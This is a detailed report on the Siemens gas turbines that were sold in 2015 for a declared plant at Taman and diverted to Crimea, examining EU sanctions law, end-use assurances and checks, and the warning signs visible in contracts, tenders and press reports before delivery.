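# The Siemens gas turbines diverted to Crimea in 2017 and their lessons for end-use checks on turbines for AI clusters

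## Background: gas turbines, the Crimea sanctions and end-use checks

In 2015 a Russian joint venture controlled by Siemens, the German engineering group, sold four large gas turbines to a Russian state company for a new power plant at Taman, in southern Russia. The contract barred their use in Crimea, the Ukrainian peninsula that Russia had annexed in 2014, and European Union law banned supplying such turbines there. By July 2017 all four were in Crimea. That August the Council of the European Union added some of the people and companies involved to a sanctions list, stating in *Council Implementing Regulation (EU) 2017/1417* (2017) that the transfer to Crimea breached the original contract of sale.

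### The companies

Seven companies matter to the story, including two with almost the same name. OAO Technopromexport signed the contract for the turbines, and OOO Technopromexport ended up owning them. OAO and OOO are Russian legal forms, roughly a joint-stock company and a limited liability company. According to the Council of the European Union, the two companies shared a Moscow address and a director general, and OOO Technopromexport was founded on 8 May 2014, less than two months after Russia annexed Crimea. The ownership figures below come mostly from *How Siemens chose to ignore the obvious*, a 2017 investigation by the Ukrainian news site Euromaidan Press. It is openly hostile to Siemens but detailed on who owned what.

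| Company | What it was | Owners in 2017 | Part in the case |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Siemens | German engineering group | Public shareholders | Majority owner of SGTT, part-owner of Interautomatika |
| Siemens Gas Turbine Technologies (SGTT) | Turbine maker in St Petersburg | Siemens 65%, Power Machines 35% | Made the turbines and sold them to OAO Technopromexport |
| Power Machines | Russian maker of power-plant machinery | Controlled by the businessman Alexei Mordashov | Minority partner in SGTT |
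| Rostec | State corporation for defence and high technology | Russian state | Controlled both Technopromexport companies |
| OAO Technopromexport | Power-plant contractor | Rostec | Signed the purchase contract; went bankrupt in 2017 |
| OOO Technopromexport | Builder of the two Crimean plants | Rostec subsidiary 99%, OAO Technopromexport 1% | Bought the turbines from OAO Technopromexport and moved them to Crimea |
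| Interautomatika | Maker of power-plant control systems | Siemens 45.72%, a Russian research institute 36.94%, OAO Technopromexport 17.34% | Took on contracts for the Crimean plants |

Siemens and its joint venture's customer were therefore fellow shareholders in Interautomatika, a company that went on to work on the Crimean plants.

### How the turbines work

A gas turbine burns gas to spin a shaft that drives a generator. The model in this case was the SGT5-2000E, described in *SGT5-2000E*, a product page from Siemens Energy, which now owns Siemens's turbine business. A compressor with 16 stages of blades draws in air and squeezes it to nearly 13 times its original pressure. Burners in two combustion chambers, big enough for a technician to walk into, then mix the air with fuel and ignite it. The hot gas expands through a four-stage turbine, spinning the shaft that drives both the compressor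 and the generator. The shaft turns 3,000 times a minute, or 50 times a second, which suits the 50-hertz grids of Europe and Russia.

The exhaust gas leaves the turbine at about 536°C, carrying a lot of energy with it. The current version converts only 37.6% of the fuel's energy into electricity. A combined-cycle unit recovers some of the rest by using the exhaust to heat a boiler, and the steam drives a second turbine with no extra fuel. Siemens Energy now rates the SGT5-2000E at 198 MW alone and 290 MW in a combined-cycle unit, where efficiency rises to 55.6%.

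The machines in this case were the Russian variant, the GTE-160, which had a lower rating. Euromaidan Press puts it at 160 MW, plus 75 MW from the steam turbine, for a total of 235 MW per unit. Four units make 940 MW, while Crimea's average consumption was about 1,100 MW by the same site's figures. Before the annexation, the peninsula had drawn some 80% of its power from mainland Ukraine. Russian factories could make the steam turbines, but their own gas turbines reached only about 32 MW, so Russia had to use a foreign design for a large, efficient gas plant.

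The core of an SGT5-2000E weighs 189 tonnes and measures about 10 metres by 4 by 4. A ship can carry it, but the shipment would be hard to hide. The turbine also can't be installed in a plant designed for a different machine, because the boiler has to suit the temperature and flow of the exhaust (558 kilograms a second in the current version), and the steam turbine has to suit the boiler. The manufacturer supplies a matched generator, ready-made pipework, and packages for air intake, fuel, lubrication and control. Engineers therefore choose the gas turbine early and design the rest of the plant around it. As a result, a buyer's orders for steam turbines, control systems and foundations also indicate which gas turbine it expects to install, and at which site.

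### What EU law prohibited

The EU built up its Crimea trade ban in steps during 2014. On 23 June, the Council of the European Union adopted *Council Regulation (EU) No 692/2014* (2014), which at first covered only imports from Crimea. On 30 July, the Council amended it with *Council Regulation (EU) No 825/2014* (2014), the first ban on supplying "key equipment" for Crimean energy, transport, telecommunications and mineral extraction.

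Press accounts differ on when the energy ban began (Euromaidan Press, for instance, dates it to 11 August 2014), but it did not cover gas turbines until 20 December 2014, when the Council of the European Union's *Council Regulation (EU) No 1351/2014* (2014) took effect. The equipment list attached to the July regulation covers pipes, pumps, drilling gear and floating platforms, but no gas turbines. The December list is far longer and includes customs headings 8411 (gas turbines) and 8406 (steam turbines).

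From 20 December 2014, Article 2b of the amended regulation made it illegal to sell, supply, transfer or export a gas turbine to anyone in Crimea, or to anyone anywhere "for use in Crimea or Sevastopol". It also bans technical assistance with making, maintaining or using these turbines, so an EU company could not lawfully service one that somebody else had taken there. Article 2c bans construction and engineering services for Crimean energy infrastructure, wherever the equipment came from. Companies had until 21 March 2015 to complete contracts made before 20 December 2014, if they gave the authorities five working days' notice, but this exception did not cover contracts signed in 2015.

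The sanctions set different thresholds for how much a seller had to know. Under Article 2b(3), the ban on sales "for use in" Crimea does not apply where there are "no reasonable grounds to determine" that the goods will be used there. Under Article 5, which dates from the original June text, people are not liable if they did not know they were breaking the rules and had "no reasonable cause to suspect" it. Reason to suspect requires much less evidence than grounds to determine, so a seller with strong hints but no proof might argue that the ban did not cover its sale, but could still have trouble claiming the protection of Article 5. Article 4 separately bans circumvention, but only for people who take part "knowingly and intentionally".

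The preamble to the December regulation calls for place of use to be assessed from "objective elements", including the destination of the shipment, the postal code of delivery, any indication of where consumption will take place and the importer's documents. The list is expressly open-ended. A delivery address in Taman and a signed statement from the buyer were therefore relevant evidence, but other facts could outweigh them. No article required a particular check. The European Commission's *Information Note to EU business on operating and/or investing in Crimea/Sevastopol* (2018) later stated that companies must judge case by case, with attention to the "end-use location".

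The Crimea regulation applied by location, so it did not cover Taman, which is in Russia's Krasnodar region, on internationally recognised Russian territory. The EU's separate sanctions on Russia, as the European Commission summarises them, covered bank finance, arms, goods for military users and certain oil projects, but not an ordinary gas-fired power station. A supplier could therefore lawfully send a turbine to Taman but not across the Kerch Strait to Crimea. *Siemens turbines delivered to Crimea despite sanctions*, the July 2017 Reuters report that two of the turbines had arrived, gives the distance as about 16 kilometres.

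Article 10 of the regulation covers EU nationals wherever they are, companies formed under the law of a member state, and business done wholly or partly within the EU. It does not mention foreign subsidiaries. SGTT was a Russian company with a Russian factory, so the regulation applied most clearly to the roles of Siemens in Germany and any EU citizens who worked on the sale. Each member state was responsible for setting and enforcing penalties. In July 2017 lawyers told Reuters that no court had yet ruled on whether a company in Siemens's position could be responsible if a third party took the turbines to Crimea.

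### Assurances, warning signs and checks

Export-control specialists have settled terms for this kind of problem, most of them developed for weapons. *Post-Shipment Control Measures* (Varisco, Brockmann and Robin, 2020), a paper on arms exports, separates the end user (who can use an item) from the end use (how they can use it), and uses "diversion" for goods that pass to an unauthorised user or use. The Crimea ban also restricts where goods can go, so diversion here means moving goods to a place, user or use other than the one declared.

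An end-use assurance is the buyer's written promise on these points. It can be a government certificate or, as at Taman, a clause in a commercial contract. The Wassenaar Arrangement (2018), a group of 42 states that coordinate their controls on arms and on goods with both civil and military uses, publishes a list of what such a promise may contain. The essential items are the parties, the goods, the declared use and a signature. Several items that would have mattered most for a turbine near Crimea are only optional: a promise to install the goods at the user's own premises, consent to on-site inspection, and a promise not to move the goods to another location within the importing country. The last item matters because Russia considered Crimea part of its territory, so a buyer could have claimed to keep a promise not to re-export while shipping the turbines to Sevastopol. The assurance therefore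 has to name either where the goods may be used or where they may not.

The same body cautions that certificates are no substitute for a full risk assessment. End-use checks, which are any steps a seller or government takes to test the promise made in a certificate, provide that assessment.

A seller should look more closely at a deal when something gives it reason to doubt the declared end use. The US export-control agency, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), calls such warning signs red flags. Its guidance for exporters, *Supplement No. 3 to Part 732*, gives examples that include an order that does not fit the buyer's needs, vague delivery dates, equipment in the wrong configuration for the stated country, and a customer who declines routine installation. Without a red flag, an American exporter may generally take the customer's word. If there is one, the exporter has a duty to inquire,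 and if the answers do not explain it, should either drop the deal or report the facts to BIS. BIS also warns companies not to "self-blind" by preventing bad news from reaching them. These American rules did not govern Siemens's conduct under EU law, but their logic is close to that of Article 5, which also depends on what a seller had cause to suspect.

A seller can check at four points, and the timing decides what it can learn.

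Before a sale, the seller can check whether the buyer has experience with such plants, whether the project has money and permits, and whether the order matches the planned capacity. For exports that need a licence, officials may also confirm that the end user exists and has a genuine need for the goods. Satisfactory results make the declared use plausible at signing, but they can't show what the buyer will do two years later, when its plans or its instructions from the government may have changed. The seller has the most leverage at this stage because it can still refuse the sale.

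Before dispatch, the seller still has the finished turbine and can send someone to inspect the site. A 189-tonne turbine needs a foundation, a gas supply and a building, which are hard to fake. An empty field does not prove bad intent, because projects run late and buyers do put equipment into storage. Even if the site looks promising, the turbine could still be shipped elsewhere after it leaves the factory.

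Installation offers the best evidence of where a turbine will be used, because the seller's engineers see it at its site. But this check happens only if the buyer lets them in. A buyer who plans to use another site can exclude them, and by the time the seller notices, the turbine has gone. Their absence then stops the project only if no one else can put the turbine into service.

The usual checks after delivery are a delivery certificate and an inspection. According to Varisco and colleagues, the certificate can show that goods reached their destination, and the inspection can show that the right user still has them, even years later. But inspectors need the importing state's consent, and some states treat the request as an affront to their sovereignty. The Wassenaar Arrangement says that nobody can enforce such visits, that regular visits cannot guarantee lasting compliance, and that their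 only benefit is information for future licensing decisions. That information offers little protection for a single sale of four turbines.

The US Commerce Department Office of Inspector General's *Audit of the Bureau of Industry and Security's Enforcement* (2026) counted 676 end-use checks related to Russia or Belarus in fiscal years 2022 and 2023. Officers rated 544 favourable and 38 unfavourable, meaning there were signs of diversion or another breach. They rated the other 94, about one in seven, unverified because they could not find the user, get into the site or establish what had become of the goods. The 80% favourable share is a poor guide to how common diversion is, because the auditors found that staff chose shipments by inconsistent methods and without any risk assessment. For example, one specialist looked for shipments to check from the previous 12 months, while another went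 back up to five years.

Officials had less opportunity to check the sale in the Siemens case. SGTT built the turbines in St Petersburg and sold them to a company in Moscow, so there was no export of finished turbines from the EU for a licensing office to examine, and most of the checking fell to the seller.

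## 2014 to March 2015: the sale for a plant at Taman

### Crimea's power shortage

When Russia annexed Crimea, the peninsula got about 80% of its electricity from mainland Ukraine, and its demand peaked at 1,430 MW, according to Euromaidan Press. The Kharkiv Human Rights Protection Group's *Germany's Siemens Company accused of scam to bypass Crimean sanctions* puts the share at 90%. Ukraine could therefore cut off most of Crimea's power, and it later did so.

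At first, Russia brought in mobile generators left over from the Sochi Olympics and laid a cable under the Kerch Strait from the Krasnodar region. But the generators were not built for permanent use, the cable could fail, and Krasnodar was short of power too. A lasting solution required building power plants on the peninsula.

According to Euromaidan Press, Russia could build either a few large plants around imported gas turbines or many small ones around Russian turbines of 25 to 50 MW, which would reportedly have cost 40% more. Estimates for the Crimean plants ran as high as 71 billion roubles (about €1.4 billion at the time), so a 40% increase could have added about 28 billion roubles. The Russian energy ministry insisted on large turbines, which Russian industry could not then supply. *Can Russia build turbines as well as Siemens?*, by the German broadcaster DW, reports that a Russian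 prototype failed its tests as late as December 2017.

### A builder for the Crimean plants

On 11 August 2014 the Russian government issued decree 790, which provided for two gas-fired plants in Crimea and a third across the strait at Taman. The Taman plant was therefore in an official plan seven months before the turbine sale, so it wasn't invented at the last minute for Siemens's benefit. Ihor Maskalevych, a Ukrainian journalist whose work KHPG summarises, still believes it was a front from the outset, meant to protect Siemens from the charge of breaking sanctions. According to Euromaidan Press, the decree gave a cost for the Crimean plants (19.8 billion roubles, far below later estimates) but none for Taman, which is consistent with his view but doesn't prove it.

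The energy ministry struggled to find a builder. According to the Russian business daily Vedomosti, as relayed by Euromaidan Press, the ministry asked power companies to move generating units to Crimea from regions that had too many, but the companies refused because they feared sanctions. The ministry then turned to Technopromexport. A Technopromexport employee told Vedomosti that President Vladimir Putin and Sergei Chemezov, the head of Rostec, had agreed on the company's role at a meeting on 13 August. A ministry official confirmed only that such a meeting had been in preparation. By 21 August Technopromexport had said publicly that it wanted to build both plants.

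On 12 September 2014 the EU put Chemezov on its sanctions list, freezing his assets and barring him from entry. *Turbinenlieferung auf die von Russland völkerrechtswidrig annektierte Halbinsel Krim* (Beck, Baerbock and colleagues, 2017), by a group of Green members of the German parliament, gives the grounds as his chairmanship of Rostec and Technopromexport's plans to build power plants in Crimea. Six months before the sale, then, a published EU legal act already contained the name of the future buyer, Technopromexport, along with its parent group, Rostec, and the forbidden project. But the EU did not list either Technopromexport company until August 2017, so OAO Technopromexport was not itself on the sanctions list when it bought the turbines.

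The Crimean plans became more specific over the winter. In October a Russian official named OAO Technopromexport as the builder and gave the capacity as 880 MW, with 220 MW in Sevastopol and 660 MW in Simferopol. On 13 February 2015 the head of the company's Sevastopol branch told a public hearing that each plant would have two 235 MW units, for a total of 940 MW, and that the first Sevastopol unit would be ready in September 2017. Euromaidan Press takes the new figure to mean that the company had already reached an arrangement with Siemens, since engineers design a plant around a particular turbine. The figure is good evidence that the planners had chosen the turbine model, but weaker evidence of an arrangement with Siemens, because a buyer can plan around a well-known product before talking to its maker.

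### The question to Berlin

Before it signed the contract, Siemens management reportedly asked the German government, between October 2014 and February 2015, whether there was any problem with sending turbines to Taman. The government had no objection as long as Siemens made sure that the equipment did not go to Crimea. This account comes from one unnamed Siemens employee quoted by the newspaper Süddeutsche Zeitung, as reported in English by Euromaidan Press.

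The government has neither confirmed nor denied this account. In September 2017, Beck and her colleagues asked when officials had first learned of the sale and how they had supported or accompanied it. The government replied that it had taken no part in negotiating the sale or carrying out the contract, but did not say when it had learned of the sale (Deutscher Bundestag, *Turbinenlieferung auf die von Russland völkerrechtswidrig annektierte Halbinsel Krim*, 2017). Both accounts could be true, since the government could have answered a company's question without joining its negotiations.

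The evidence of contact after the signing is firmer. On 14 July 2015 Rainer Sontowski, a state secretary in the economics ministry, told parliament that the government knew of Siemens's plan to deliver turbines to the Krasnodar region (Deutscher Bundestag, *Schriftliche Fragen*, 2015). Siemens had assured the government that the contract allowed use only in that region, and that in practice its own technicians would confirm the location when they put the turbines into service. Sontowski added that the government had no concrete knowledge of any plan to supply turbines for use in Crimea.

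If Siemens did ask in advance, the answer it got was of little use as an end-use check, because it restated the law and left Siemens to work out where the turbines would really go. The German government took the same position in 2017, when it told the Bundestag that supplying gas turbines to Russia was not prohibited and that a site's distance from Crimea was irrelevant. It added that officials did not need to remind a company of its duties under sanctions law and did not usually do so.

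The consultation suggests that Siemens took care, which would help a seller claiming it had no reasonable cause to suspect a breach. But a manager who asks whether a sale to Taman might cause trouble over Crimea has evidently thought about diversion, which would weaken that claim.

### Parties, date and price

The contract followed in March 2015. The Council of the European Union names OAO Technopromexport as SGTT's contracting party and describes the turbines as "declared to be destined" for a power plant in Taman. It also states that Sergey Topor-Gilka led the negotiations with SGTT as director general of OOO Technopromexport, the company that later moved the turbines to Crimea. He also headed OAO Technopromexport. If the Council is right about his role, SGTT was negotiating with the head of both companies from the start, although only OAO Technopromexport signed.

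Some official texts describe the seller differently. The preamble to the same Council regulation refers to an original sale by "a company established in the Union", and according to the German government's 2017 reply, OAO Technopromexport bought the turbines from Siemens AG, the German parent. The better evidence indicates that SGTT was the seller. The Council's entries for Topor-Gilka and for both Technopromexport companies name it, and so does a Reuters report that the Ukrainian news agency UNIAN carried in *Turbines Siemens supplied to Russia could re-emerge in occupied Crimea*. In that report, Nikolai Rotmistrov, a Siemens manager in Russia, confirmed that Taman was the site in the contract.

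Sources also give different days. Euromaidan Press gives 10 March and a contract number in its long investigation, but 15 March in the shorter version, *Siemens' Crimea sanctions break* (2017). Beck and colleagues also give 15 March, citing the German press. The difference doesn't matter legally, since the ban on supplying gas turbines to Crimea was already in force on both dates.

The whole contract was worth close to €213 million and each turbine cost €27.95 million, according to Siemens's July 2017 court papers, as reported by Forbes Russia and relayed by Euromaidan Press. The four turbines that SGTT delivered therefore cost about €112 million. The order also included extra equipment and services, such as better earthquake resistance.

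According to the same account, the contract provided for seven turbines, not four, which would explain the total. Seven turbines at the stated price come to about €196 million, leaving some €17 million for extras. With only four turbines, the extras would have to cost about €101 million, nearly as much as the turbines themselves. But this explanation is an inference from the prices, and the Reuters report in UNIAN mentions a purchase of four. KHPG's article gives €167 million for the four turbines, without a breakdown.

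### Where the turbines were built

According to most reports from 2017, SGTT built the turbines in Russia. DW and Gas Processing News' *Siemens rethinks some Russian business after turbines moved to Crimea* (2017) both attribute them to the joint venture. SGTT's plant near St Petersburg opened only on 18 June 2015, three months after the signing. Meduza's *Siemens to bypass sanctions and work in Crimea* (2015), a summary of Vedomosti's reporting, calls the order the new plant's first contract and says the buyer had already made a down payment.

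German prosecutors describe a different route. In the charge sheet, they allege that the accused helped export turbines worth €111 million from Hamburg to St Petersburg, according to Reuters' *Germany charges five with helping illegal turbine sales to Crimea* (2024). That value almost exactly matches the contract price of four turbines, which suggests that the shipments contained complete or nearly complete machines rather than just a few parts for a Russian factory. The two accounts may be compatible if Siemens made the main components in Germany and SGTT finished or fitted out the turbines in Russia.

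Where the turbines were made affects how directly EU law applied. If SGTT built them in St Petersburg, a prosecutor would have to rely on what Siemens staff in Germany did. The case would be more direct if they were shipped from Hamburg, because the ban covers exports from EU territory for use in Crimea, as the German government told the Bundestag in 2017. German customs officials would also have had a chance to check the shipment, unlike a sale made wholly inside Russia, but an export declaration naming Taman would have shown a lawful destination.

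### What the buyer promised

The contract contained an end-use assurance with at least two parts, the first of which limited where the turbines could be used. According to Euromaidan Press's account of Siemens's court papers, the contract named the Taman peninsula as the place of use and expressly prohibited use in Crimea. Siemens told the German government that the permitted area was the broader Krasnodar region. Either version closed the loophole that a simple promise not to re-export would have left.

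The second part concerned the electricity, and here the sources differ in a way that matters:

- In Euromaidan Press's version, OAO Technopromexport guaranteed that it would not use the turbines at plants connected to the Crimean grid.
- KHPG describes a narrower ban on plants that supply Crimea directly.
- Akin Gump's *Russia Sanctions* (2017), a law firm's summary of media reports, has the buyer promising not to export power from the turbines to Crimea.

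The buyer would have had trouble keeping the broadest version of its promise even at Taman. The energy minister, Aleksandr Novak, told the newspaper Kommersant in December 2014 that the plant's purpose was to "increase the reliability of energy supply to Crimea". By April 2015 his ministry was asking for weekly progress reports on the high-voltage lines across the strait and on the Taman peninsula. Once those lines were working, a plant at Taman would feed a network linked to Crimea. The narrower wording would allow this, provided the plant had no dedicated line to Crimea.

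EU law did not require a promise about the grid, so including one looks cautious. Euromaidan Press calls a plant at Taman a grey area but concedes that Siemens would probably have been within the law if Russia had built one there. But if the contract did forbid any connection to the Crimean grid, Siemens had reason to ask how a plant with Novak's stated purpose could comply.

### Ordering before the tender

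When SGTT signed, the government had not yet held a tender to build the Taman plant. Vedomosti asked Dietrich Moeller, the head of Siemens in Russia, about this in April 2016. He replied that this was not surprising, because buyers commonly order the main equipment first, then hold the tender, then build.

The engineering partly supports him, because the rest of a plant depends on which gas turbine is chosen. The lack of a construction contract in March 2015 therefore did not prove bad faith.

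Euromaidan Press and Mykhailo Honchar, an energy expert it interviewed, object that planning a power station normally takes at least three years, and that Russia had no plan for a gas plant at Taman before the annexation. Honchar said that for ten years Russia had intended to meet the region's power shortage by adding reactors at the Rostov nuclear plant. This may only show that the annexation changed Russia's needs, since the new cable would draw power from a region already short of it.

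Moeller's answer explains why a buyer might order turbines before a tender, as is usual in the industry, but not why OAO Technopromexport would commit more than €200 million before one. Ordering early is a sensible risk for a company that expects to build the plant, or for a state that will give the turbines to whichever company builds it. OAO Technopromexport had no assurance of winning a tender at Taman, and the government had already assigned it to build two plants in Crimea. Its order also exceeded the capacity planned for Taman.

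Euromaidan Press also objects that the parties agreed the sale in secret, without the public tender it believes Russian law required of a state company. It accuses Siemens of agreeing to break that law. This accusation goes further than the evidence supports, because any duty to hold a tender would fall on the state-owned buyer. The German government told parliament that it had no information of its own about why the contract had stayed secret.

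### What cancellation could achieve

Moeller told Vedomosti that Siemens had "not only checked everything" but had also written every possible condition into the contract to make sure the turbines went only to Taman. If Rostec tried to send them to Crimea, he said, "then the contract will be annulled". He added that the turbines were so large that their location was visible from space.

The right to cancel was an effective safeguard before delivery, because SGTT would still have the turbines and Rostec had no other source for them. Siemens' *Extended Reservation Clause*, a standard term that the parent company uses elsewhere, also works at this stage. It frees Siemens from performing an agreement if sanctions prevent it from doing so. The Taman contract may have used other wording, but Moeller was describing a similar right to refuse.

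After delivery, the same right was much less useful. Cancelling a contract ends the seller's obligations and may entitle it to have the goods back, but to recover a 189-tonne turbine Siemens needed either the buyer's cooperation or a court with power over the place where the turbine stood. In practice this meant a Russian court, which would have to rule against a Russian state company on a project that the president had reportedly approved himself. Meduza's *A Moscow court says Russia doesn't have to give back the four* (2017) reports that when Siemens did sue, the court refused to order the turbines' return and also refused to strike out the Crimea clauses, which left the buyer's promise valid.

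In a later application to have the turbines impounded, Siemens argued that once they were installed, return would be "difficult if not impossible", according to Interfax-Ukraine's *Court once more rejects Siemens request to impound turbines supplied to Crimea*. Siemens might learn from a satellite image that a turbine had reached Crimea, but by then it would be too late to use its right to withhold delivery.

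Annulment was also not much of a threat to this buyer. When a sale is annulled, the seller normally returns the money and the buyer returns the goods. Siemens renewed an offer to do this in July 2017, according to Interfax-Ukraine's *Siemens says all four 'Taman' turbines illegally shipped to Crimea*. A commercial buyer with surplus turbines might have accepted, but Rostec could not have used the €112 million refund to buy replacements, because no Russian factory made them and no EU supplier could lawfully sell them for Crimea.

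The promise also bound only OAO Technopromexport, which later resold the turbines to OOO Technopromexport. Siemens therefore had to pursue an owner that had not signed the original contract, even though the same man had run both companies.

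## 2015 to 2017: the warning signs in public records

Siemens could refuse to hand over the turbines as long as SGTT still had them. DW's *Siemens sells Russia firm over turbine scandal* includes a company statement that all four were delivered in the summer of 2016, about 15 months after the contract. Evidence that came out in those 15 months could still have stopped the delivery, but after that it could at most help Siemens find the turbines or withhold parts.

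### Four turbines for a plant with room for two

The most basic warning sign was that the capacity of the four turbines matched the capacity planned for Crimea. At 235 MW per combined-cycle unit, the four turbines would make 940 MW. Technopromexport planned two units at Sevastopol and two at Simferopol, which is 470 MW per plant and 940 MW in total. The Russian government confirmed the 470 MW figure in an order of 8 October 2015.

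The government wanted a smaller plant at Taman. Novak, the energy minister, gave its capacity as 660 MW in December 2014, three months before the sale, and cut it to 450 MW in January 2016. The tender that followed allowed up to 10% more, or 495 MW.

| Plant | Planned capacity | Whole 235 MW units that fit | Capacity left over |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sevastopol | 470 MW | 2 | None |
| Simferopol | 470 MW | 2 | None |
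| Taman, December 2014 plan | 660 MW | 2 | 190 MW |
| Taman, 2016 tender | 495 MW at most | 2 | 25 MW |

A third unit would have brought Taman to 705 MW, 7% over the 2014 plan, which might have seemed acceptable. Under the 2016 plan, three units would have exceeded even the upper limit by 42%. So from January 2016, at most two of the four units had a planned site outside Crimea. According to one account, the contract covered seven turbines. If that is correct, the full order was 1,645 MW and the mismatch was much larger.

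In March 2015 there were still two innocent ways to explain the figures. One was that the gas turbines would run without steam turbines, which is possible but less efficient. Official papers put the output of each gas turbine at between 165 and 186 MW, and four at 165 MW make exactly 660 MW. This explanation no longer held after August 2015, when OOO Technopromexport set out to buy four steam turbines to go with them.

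The other is a second plant. Euromaidan Press' *Siemens to help provide forbidden power to Crimea*, a translation of a German newspaper article from summer 2015, mentions plans for a 600 MW station near Novorossiysk, also in the Krasnodar region. That station could have taken the other two units. The 2016 tender ruled this out too, because its limit applied to all new plants in an area that included both Taman and Novorossiysk.

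Siemens could do this calculation on the day SGTT signed, but outsiders could not do it until they learned of the sale on 30 June 2015.

### June 2015: the Vedomosti report

On that day Vedomosti reported that Technopromexport had bought turbines from SGTT for two new power plants in Crimea. *Russia to Buy Gas Turbines for Crimea From Siemens Subsidiary* (2015), The Moscow Times' same-day summary, attributes the report to a government official and someone close to one of the parties to the deal.

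According to Meduza, one source told Vedomosti that the contract was for a plant in the Krasnodar region, and another said the equipment was for Crimea. Both could be right, since a source also explained that the turbines would go first to Taman, in the Krasnodar region, as a formality to get around the sanctions. Vedomosti reported that the operators could maintain the turbines by buying spare parts from Siemens in China or Iran and hiring technicians in Russia.

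Siemens was in a much better position than other readers to judge Vedomosti's report. It knew from its own contract that the report had the seller, the buyer, the season of signing and the number of turbines right, so at least one of the anonymous sources had real access to the deal. That made the claim about Crimea worth taking seriously, even though anonymous sources can be wrong and Technopromexport insisted that the turbines were for Krasnodar. Siemens replied on 2 July that it had "no reason to believe" the turbines were destined for Crimea. Two years later, Coynash (2017) judged in *The True Cost of Siemens Collaboration in Violating Crimea Sanctions* that Vedomosti had been right in every detail.

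The German article also quoted a corporate lawyer, Nikolai Zaichenko, who said that under Russian property law a supplier cannot forbid its buyer to resell goods or send them to another region. Resale was the right risk to worry about, but he may have overstated the law, since the Moscow court later did not invalidate the contract's Crimea clauses.

### August to October 2015: the steam turbines and the resale

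Construction of both Crimean plants began in August 2015. A board at the Sevastopol site named OOO Technopromexport as the developer, although nobody had announced that it was taking over from OAO Technopromexport.

On 21 August OOO Technopromexport opened its first tender, for four steam turbines with their generators, at a maximum price of about 4.2 billion roubles (€56.4 million). The company wanted them for 235 MW combined-cycle units and asked for delivery to Taman. Power Machines, Siemens's partner in SGTT, won the tender.

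A Ukrainian press article summarised in UNIAN's *Germany's Siemens produces turbines for annexed Crimea bypassing sanctions* found that the company's procurement plan gave a different destination for this equipment, Simferopol and Sevastopol. The article concluded that the Taman plant was only a "virtual" stop on the way to Crimea. Euromaidan Press, which reviewed the same company's plans in 2017, lists the steam turbines under Taman, so either the company changed the entry or somebody misread it. The plans as a whole point more clearly to Crimea. Of the 730 purchases OOO Technopromexport had planned by mid-2017, 666 were for Crimea, 57 for its Moscow office and six for Taman.

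The remaining purchase was for storage in St Petersburg, and it relates to a sale that the two Technopromexport companies had kept quiet. It went as follows:

1. In March 2015 OAO Technopromexport agreed to buy the turbines from SGTT at €27.95 million each, or €111.8 million for four.
2. On 16 October 2015 it signed a contract to supply four gas turbines with matching specifications to OOO Technopromexport for €129.18 million.
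3. On 21 December 2015 it issued the first invoice, for 1.97 billion roubles. Three more of roughly the same size followed on 19 February, 2 March and 4 April 2016. Euromaidan Press takes these four to be the turbines themselves.
4. Between 4 April and 14 July 2016 it issued eight smaller invoices, probably for generators and auxiliary equipment, which brought the total to 11.6 billion roubles.

The price was €129.18 million before value-added tax, or €152,432,400 with it. Forbes Russia took the first figure from Siemens's court papers. The second is given as including tax in a filing in OAO Technopromexport's bankruptcy case, and it is exactly 18% higher than the first.

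Euromaidan Press puts the profit on the resale at €17.38 million and suspects that officials enriched themselves. This is hard to establish from the prices, because the €111.8 million covers only the turbines, while the resale seems to have included generators and other equipment that OAO Technopromexport had paid for separately. The company may even have sold at a loss.

The change of owner was a much stronger warning sign than the price. OAO Technopromexport had promised SGTT to keep the turbines out of Crimea, and seven months later it agreed to sell them to the company that was building the Crimean plants. The tax or financing reasons a group may have for moving assets between subsidiaries would not explain why it chose one whose construction work was almost entirely in Crimea.

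Outsiders had little chance of noticing the resale when it happened, because the contract does not appear in the state procurement register. The date of the sale became widely known only through the 2017 litigation in Moscow. Kyiv Post's *Court postpones preliminary hearing* reports that Siemens asked the court there to annul the deal. The bankruptcy filing with the contract number, price and invoices is dated 17 February 2017, five months before Forbes wrote about the court papers.

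One earlier hint appeared on 31 March 2016, when OOO Technopromexport published a tender for storing gas turbines in St Petersburg from December 2015 to June 2016. OAO Technopromexport won it. The storage period began in the month of the first invoice. Anyone who found the tender could have asked why the builder of the Crimean plants was paying to store gas turbines in SGTT's home city.

### January to March 2016: a smaller plant and renamed tenders

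The United States put OAO Technopromexport under sanctions in December 2015. A month later Novak cut the Taman plan to 450 MW, and on 18 February 2016 the Russian government ordered a tender.

Russia's grid operator, SO UPS, set out the terms in its 2016 guide for bidders, *Конкурентный отбор мощности новых генерирующих объектов*. Besides the overall limit, the terms capped each generating set at 230 MW. A 235 MW combined-cycle unit probably qualified, because its gas and steam turbines drive separate generators. If officials had applied the cap to the whole unit, none of the four units would have qualified.

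The guide also contains the best evidence that Russia had a real need for a plant near Taman. Demand in the south-western part of the Krasnodar region had peaked at 1,075 MW that winter, while local power stations could supply only about 96 MW, so nearly all the power came in over long transmission lines. SO UPS expected the area to need another 450 MW by 2019. It traced the shortage through three successive national grid plans, the earliest from June 2013, nine months before the annexation. Euromaidan Press points out that the latest of these plans, from September 2015, included both Crimean plants but no plant at Taman. That is a reason to doubt how firm the project was, but the power shortage existed either way. A seller could reasonably believe that a plant would be built at Taman, but not that it would need four of these turbines.

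The strongest public evidence came from tenders for control systems, the hardware and software that run a power plant. On 29 January 2016 OOO Technopromexport invited bids for two sets, one for Sevastopol and one for Simferopol. Each plant was to have two 235 MW units with gas turbines of 176.8 MW. On 2 March the company cancelled both tenders, citing a need to change the terms of reference. On 31 March it published them again, this time for "Taman1" and "Taman2".

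Euromaidan Press compared the two versions and found them almost identical:

- "Taman1" had the same climate data as Sevastopol.
- It also had the Sevastopol plant's contract number and contract date, 12 March 2015.
- All four sets of documents listed the same project developer.
- The Crimean plants had street addresses, but the Taman plants had none.
- "Taman2" had no contract number at all.

Two plants with two 235 MW units each come to 940 MW, but six weeks earlier the government had capped the whole area at 495 MW, and no company had yet won the right to build even one plant there. A hurried official might have reused an old document as a template, which could explain the climate data and perhaps even the contract number, but not the capacity.

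An institute belonging to Rosatom, the Russian state nuclear corporation, won the reissued tender on 13 May. In July the news agency RIA reported that Ivan Kamenskikh, a senior Rosatom official, had said the contract was for power plants in Crimea. His statement publicly contradicted the stated destination, Taman.

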